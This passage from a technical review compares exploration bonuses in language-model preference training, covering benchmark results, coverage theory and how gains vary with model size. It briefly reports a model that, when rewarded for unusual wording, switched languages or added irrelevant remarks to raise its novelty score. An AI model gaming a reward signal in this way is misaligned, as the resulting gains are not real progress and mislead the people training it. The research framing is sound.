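Dropping the division accounts for 3.8 of the 6.4 points. Rewarding different meanings adds 2.9 points with the division and 2.6 without it, which is about the same as DPO's gain from exploration bonuses. Each score comes from one trained model. On Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, plain GRPO without the division and Darling scored nearly the same, at 68.1 and 68.8. Darling also scored 7.1 points higher than plain GRPO on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but without the same ablation it is unclear how much of that gain came from diversity.

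The baseline with the bonus most like XPO's is a version of GRPO that gives extra reward to answers with a low probability under the model. It scored below plain GRPO on AlpacaEval 2 at both model sizes, by 3.1 and 3.8 points, which suggests that low probability is a poor guide to which answers to reinforce. It did better on a separate creative-writing benchmark.

### Bonuses when a program checks the answer

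In mathematics, a program can often check the final answer, so every sample gets a reliable reward without being labelled. This removes the danger that a policy seeking novelty will exploit a faulty reward model, but it also means the results provide little evidence on whether exploration saves preference labels.

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, tested an uncertainty bonus with PPO. PPO already trains a critic, a network that predicts the final reward from a partial answer. They gave the critic several output heads, trained each on a different random part of the data, and rewarded the language model for text on which the heads disagreed. Starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, plain PPO averaged 46.5 percent on four mathematics benchmarks, while versions with 2, 4, 8 and 16 heads averaged 46.6, 48.5, 48.1 and 48.6 percent. Averaging several heads can also make the critic steadier, so separating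 that benefit from the effect of exploration would require a run with the extra heads but no bonus.

With GRPO, Dai and colleagues used a simpler bonus for answers to which the model assigned low probability, and capped it at a fixed fraction of the ordinary reward. The average rose from 48.2 to 50.6 with the best of four schedules for reducing the bonus over time. That schedule kept the bonus strong early and then removed it abruptly, much as XPO's experiment set its bonus to zero in the last round. The average gain across the four schedules was 1.1 points, and a constant bonus gave no gain.

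They first tried counting how often the model produced each kind of answer, but most solutions fell into the same few groups because the numerical summaries of long reasoning were so similar. COPO's counts also depend on a frozen model's representation of the answer, so they may have the same weakness on reasoning tasks.

Crude measures of novelty can fail even with a perfect checker. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual wording on mathematics problems, the model often switched to another language or added remarks about how hard the problem was. Its accuracy was 22.5 percent, compared with 23.4 percent for plain GRPO and 26.9 percent when they rewarded differences in meaning instead. A survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), also warns that incoherent text can raise a novelty score, and it lists systematic comparison of these bonuses as future work.

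## Whether gains depend on model size and the starting model's coverage

In theory, exploration helps most when the starting model rarely produces good answers, because plain sampling then takes a long time to find them. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* reports the closest test of this in preference training, a mathematics experiment in which an exploration bonus added five to six points, more than in any of the paper's chat tests. The evidence on model size is weaker, because nearly all the comparisons used models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and size and coverage usually changed together.

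### Mathematics problems the model seldom solves

Li, Oh and Li started from Qwen2.5-7B and about 17,000 mathematics problems. They removed the 5,000 that the model solved within two attempts, which left 12,000. A program checked the answers, and each training pair contained one correct and one wrong answer. They trained the model with plain DPO and with the three versions of GEB.

The reported measure is pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 sampled answers to a problem is correct. If $p_x$ is the chance that a single answer to problem $x$ is correct, then

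$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_x\big[1 - (1-p_x)^k\big]$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and larger values of $k$ favor models with more varied answers. Suppose a test has two problems. Model A always solves the first and never solves the second, so it scores 50 percent on both pass@1 and pass@16. Model B solves each problem 20 percent of the time, so it scores 20 percent on pass@1 and 97 percent on pass@16. Model B is more useful if a program can pick out the correct answer or if training will continue, but model A is better for someone who gets a single answer.

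| Pass@16, percent | Plain DPO | GEB, $-\pi$ | GEB, $1/\pi$ | GEB, arctanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.80 | 92.80 | 93.00 | 92.80 |
| OlympiadBench | 57.78 | 64.59 | 65.78 | 64.59 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.23 | 28.23 | 29.48 | 29.38 |
| Average | 56.94 | 61.87 | 62.75 | 62.26 |

OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, provides the strongest evidence. The scores match whole numbers of solved problems out of 675, so the three versions of GEB solved 46 to 54 more problems than plain DPO. That is three to four times the error expected from the choice of problems. The gain on AIME 2025 is fewer than two of its 30 problems. All three versions are compared with the same DPO run, and the paper reports no repeat runs of this experiment. Two versions have identical scores on two of the three benchmarks, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

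The paper gives no score for the starting model, so the gain has two possible explanations. GEB may have discovered solutions that the starting model could not reach, or it may have only preserved variety in the model's answers that plain DPO reduced. Either would raise GEB's pass@16 relative to DPO's. Pass@1 scores would also help, since they would show whether single answers improved.

The filter also keeps many problems that the model can solve fairly often. If the model solves a problem 30 percent of the time, it has a 49 percent chance of failing both attempts, which keeps the problem in the set. Problems for which the model never samples a correct answer can't supply training pairs, because every pair needs a correct answer. The experiment therefore tests moderately rare correct answers, and without a matching run on the 5,000 easier problems, it can't show that the gain depends on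 difficulty. The chat experiments provide little help with this comparison because they used different models, a different oracle and a different measure.

Li, Oh and Li used bonus strengths of 50 for the $-\pi$ version, 0.05 for $1/\pi$ and 0.000005 for arctanh. If each token in a 400-token solution has a probability of 80 percent, the whole solution has a probability of about $10^{-39}$. With a probability that small, the $-\pi$ bonus would do nothing and the $1/\pi$ bonus would overwhelm the rest of the loss. The code presumably rescales the probability, perhaps by averaging over tokens, so the published formulas may not describe the tested losses exactly.

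Rarity is much more extreme in the simulation in the paper's appendix, where plain DPO settled on an inferior option out of 1,000 and GEB found the best one. In each of 5,000 rounds, the model drew 64 options to form 32 labelled pairs, so plain DPO failed even with 160,000 labels.

The simulation shows that plain training can get stuck and that a bonus can prevent it, but the setting makes exploration unusually easy. With only 1,000 options, almost any push away from the common ones will eventually reach the best. A language model has far more possible answers, and most of the rare ones are nonsense. It also shares weights between similar answers, so plain training may approach a rare good answer through more common ones that resemble it. In the simulation, a label on one option gives no information about the others.

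### Why chat benchmarks may be a weak test

On everyday requests, a capable model often produces an acceptable answer by chance. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 32.0 percent on AlpacaEval 2 before any further training. If each answer to a prompt has a 30 percent chance of winning, 16 samples will include at least one winner 99.7 percent of the time. If each has a 5 percent chance, they will still include one 56 percent of the time. Plain training then only has to make these answers more common.

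The paper's own training runs are consistent with this. Plain online DPO, with no bonus, raised the win rate to 39.8, 43.2 and 45.4 percent over three rounds and was still improving at the end. Offline DPO reached 41.3 percent after three passes through its data. On Reddit summaries, with a much smaller Pythia model and five repeats, online DPO also kept improving over five rounds, while offline training on the first round's answers levelled off early and then got worse.

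An average win rate can hide prompts on which the model almost never does well. A rate of 32 percent could mean that the model has about a 32 percent chance of winning on every prompt, or that it always wins on about a third of them and never on the rest. A chat benchmark would test exploration better if researchers sampled many answers to each prompt from the starting model and reported gains separately for the prompts on which none of them won, since the exploration bonus should make the largest difference on those prompts.

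This may also be why Oh and colleagues found random selection hard to beat. They suggest that preference training mostly changes a modern model's style, but they did not measure how often the starting models produced good answers, so their experiments do not test the explanation directly.

### Measuring coverage

Theorists measure coverage by comparing the starting model with the model that training is meant to reach. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, use the worst-case ratio

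$$C_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi^*$ is the ideal model. If the ideal model gives an answer half the time and the starting model gives it one time in a million, the ratio is at least 500,000.

XPO's guarantee already implied that poor coverage need not increase the number of labels, but they prove that it does increase the amount of computation. In their setting, where the probability of an answer depends on a weighted sum of known features, the number of answers that any method must sample is, in the worst case, at least of the order of

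$$\min\Big\{ C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta} \Big\}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. In the example above, with a small enough beta, training would have to generate hundreds of thousands of answers even if the oracle labelled very few of them. Exploration can spare the people who supply labels, but it cannot spare the machines that generate answers.

Foster and colleagues also prove that methods like XPO, which explore only by changing the training loss, cannot in general both use few labels and run fast, even when coverage is good. Their own algorithm does both by sampling extra answers from the starting model and choosing which ones to try. That approach is closer to SEA and AERO, which search 20 answers per prompt, than to adding a bonus to the loss. The theorem covers the worst case in a simplified model, so it does not explain the measured differences between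 those methods, but it is consistent with their direction.

A worst-case ratio can depend on a single freak answer. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a more informative measure, the coverage profile:

$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat{\pi}) = \Pr_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat{\pi}(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

This is the share of answers from a good distribution $\pi$ that the model $\hat{\pi}$ makes at least $N$ times less likely than $\pi$ does. When this share is low, roughly $N$ samples from the model should be enough to find a good answer.

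They measured the coverage profile on an artificial graph-reasoning task where they knew the target distribution exactly. As the model trained to imitate the data, its KL divergence from the target kept falling, but its coverage sometimes got worse. At large $N$, the coverage profile also predicted pass@$N$ better than KL divergence did. A model can therefore score better on the usual training measure and still be a worse starting point for exploration.

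In most real tasks nobody can compute the profile, because it requires the exact probabilities of the target distribution. Preference training with a reward model as the oracle is a partial exception. The ratio of the ideal model's probability to the starting model's is $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, and one can estimate $Z(x)$ by sampling answers from the starting model and averaging $e^{r/\beta}$. But that average depends heavily on the answers with the highest reward, and if they are too rare to appear in the sample, the estimate will make coverage look much better than it is.

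Nobody appears to have measured coverage directly during preference training. *Coverage Improvement* proves that plain online DPO improves coverage from round to round, but its experiments report only win rates, rewards and academic benchmark scores. The GEB paper reports probabilities under the starting model, but these measure how far training moved the models, not coverage. The most practical substitute is the starting model's pass@$k$ at a large $k$ on problems with checkable answers.

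### Exploration from strong and weak models

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, tested a wide range of models without training them. Their method, RepExp, has a model write a large pool of answers and then chooses a varied subset for a program to check. It represents each answer by the model's internal state and repeatedly picks the one with the highest novelty score, which measures how much an answer differs from those already chosen. The novelty formula is nearly the same as the uncertainty formula in DEPO and ActiveDPO. They compared RepExp with random choice from the same pool by counting how many answers the program had to check before finding a correct one.

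Stronger models gained more. By the paper's measure of efficiency, Qwen2.5-14B needed less than half as many checks on three mathematics benchmarks and one coding benchmark. Qwen2.5-32B benefited on almost every task. Weak models such as Qwen2.5-0.5B gained nothing or did worse than with random choice. For a given model, though, the largest gains came on the hardest questions. On the hardest puzzles in Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, Phi-4 needed about a third as many checks.

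The two findings seem to conflict, since correct answers are rare both for weak models and on hard questions, but a simple calculation shows how both can hold. Suppose plain training labels two random answers to a question, while an exploring method picks two from 20 and always includes a correct one if any of the 20 is correct.

| Chance that one answer is correct | Correct answer among 2 | Correct answer among 20 | Largest possible gain |
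|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 75.0 percent | 100.0 percent | 25.0 points |
| 10 percent | 19.0 percent | 87.8 percent | 68.8 points |
| 1 percent | 2.0 percent | 18.2 percent | 16.2 points |
| 0.1 percent | 0.2 percent | 2.0 percent | 1.8 points |

The gain is largest when about one answer in eight is correct. It is small when correct answers are common or so rare that even the larger pool seldom contains one. A hard question that falls in the middle of this range for a strong model may be too hard for a weak one. GEB's filtered problems probably included many in the favourable range. Over several rounds, training can extend the range by making rare correct answers more common, but a correct answer must first appear in a sample.

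Coverage may not fully explain why strong models gained more. RepExp uses each model's own internal state to measure how answers differ, and this measure is probably better in a stronger model. Using one fixed model to represent every model's answers would separate this effect from coverage. Even with a good model, the novelty measure can favor bad answers. When Tuyls and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, RepExp stopped helping, probably because incoherent answers also look new.

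The RepExp training experiments used only one model size, adding the novelty value to GRPO's reward for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Plain GRPO improved pass@$k$ at small $k$ but fell below the starting model at large $k$. RepExp largely prevented that fall. On AIME 2024, it did as well with 80 samples as plain GRPO did with 256. If plain DPO also narrows the range of a model's answers, some of GEB's pass@16 gain may come from avoiding that narrowing. GRPO and DPO may differ here, and checking would require the score of GEB's starting model, which is missing.

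### Evidence across model sizes

Several studies tested more than one model size within a family. The table gives the gain over the same training without exploration, except for RepExp, which involved no training in this test.

| Method | Models | How the gain changed with size |
|---|---|---|
| XPO | Pythia, 1 to 6.9 billion | Slight gain at 1 billion, none at larger sizes |
| Largest-margin selection | Pythia, 1 to 6.9 billion | Large early gain at 1 billion, none visible at 6.9 billion |
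| SEA | Pythia, 1 to 6.9 billion | Gain at all three sizes |
| Curiosity bonus with PPO | Gemma, 2 and 7 billion | +0.33, then +0.21 on MT-Bench |
| Curiosity bonus with PPO | Llama 3.2, 1 and 3 billion | +0.47, then +0.10 on MT-Bench |
| AERO | Llama 3.2 at 1 billion, Llama 3 at 8 billion | +2.9, then +3.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 |
| Darling with GRPO | Llama, 8 and 70 billion | +6.4, then +7.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 |
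| RepExp | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 32 billion | None or negative at the smallest size, consistent at the largest |

The Pythia experiments come closest to varying only model size. The Pythia models were trained on the same text in the same order, and the experiments used the same task, oracle and label budget. The results show no general trend with size, since two simple methods lost their advantage as the models grew while SEA kept its advantage. The experiments also do not separate size from coverage, because larger Pythia models write better summaries even before preference training.

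The other rows are harder to interpret. Singhal and colleagues call their 8-billion-parameter test a scaling check, but it used one seed and fewer updates than the smaller runs, and the two Llama models come from different releases. The curiosity bonus raised MT-Bench scores less on the larger model in both families, but it raised the training reward more on the larger Llama. Darling's gains at both sizes also include the effect of a change to GRPO unrelated to diversity.

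Comparisons between starting models of similar size but different training also give weak evidence that weaker models may gain more. SELM's final lead over iterative DPO was 2.1 points when starting from Zephyr-7B and 1.5 points from the stronger Llama-3-8B-Instruct. COPO's leads were 4.7 and 2.4 points, respectively. However, the differences between starting models are within the noise of single runs, and COPO's baseline probably came from another paper.

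There is very little evidence above 30 billion parameters. RepExp selected answers without training in its 32-billion-parameter test, and Darling trained against a finished reward model in its 70-billion-parameter test. Neither test collected new preference labels. No published study at that scale appears to compare online DPO with and without an exploration bonus, or with random and active selection.

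Oh and colleagues make the main argument that larger models will gain less from explicit exploration. Better pretraining makes good answers more common from the start, so random sampling misses fewer of them. Active selection protected Gemma-2B from collapse, but that benefit also mostly disappeared on stronger models. Oh and colleagues leave open what happens above 70 billion parameters, where training may behave differently.

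*Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside preference training. A vision-language model with 3 billion parameters learned more from exploring without rewards than one with 7 billion. The paper suggests that the larger model's behaviour was harder to change because it was already more settled. But on some benchmarks the larger model also got worse when it trained with rewards throughout, so the problem may have been the training signal rather than exploration.

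Exploration may help stronger models more. Once a model handles everyday requests well, developers turn to problems it solves only occasionally, where searching for unusual answers can help most. A strong model's rare answers are also more likely to be sensible than a weak model's. RepExp's results support this argument for mathematics and code, where a program can check answers. When a reward model scores the answers instead, it may score unusual ones incorrectly.

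The two arguments differ mainly in whether the problems stay the same as models improve. On a fixed set of ordinary requests, a stronger model should have less to gain from exploration. If the problems get harder too, the gain need not shrink. One could test this by choosing a separate set of problems for each model size, so that every starting model solves, say, 5 percent of its set on a single attempt. Any remaining difference in the gain from exploration would then have more to do with model size than with initial success rate.
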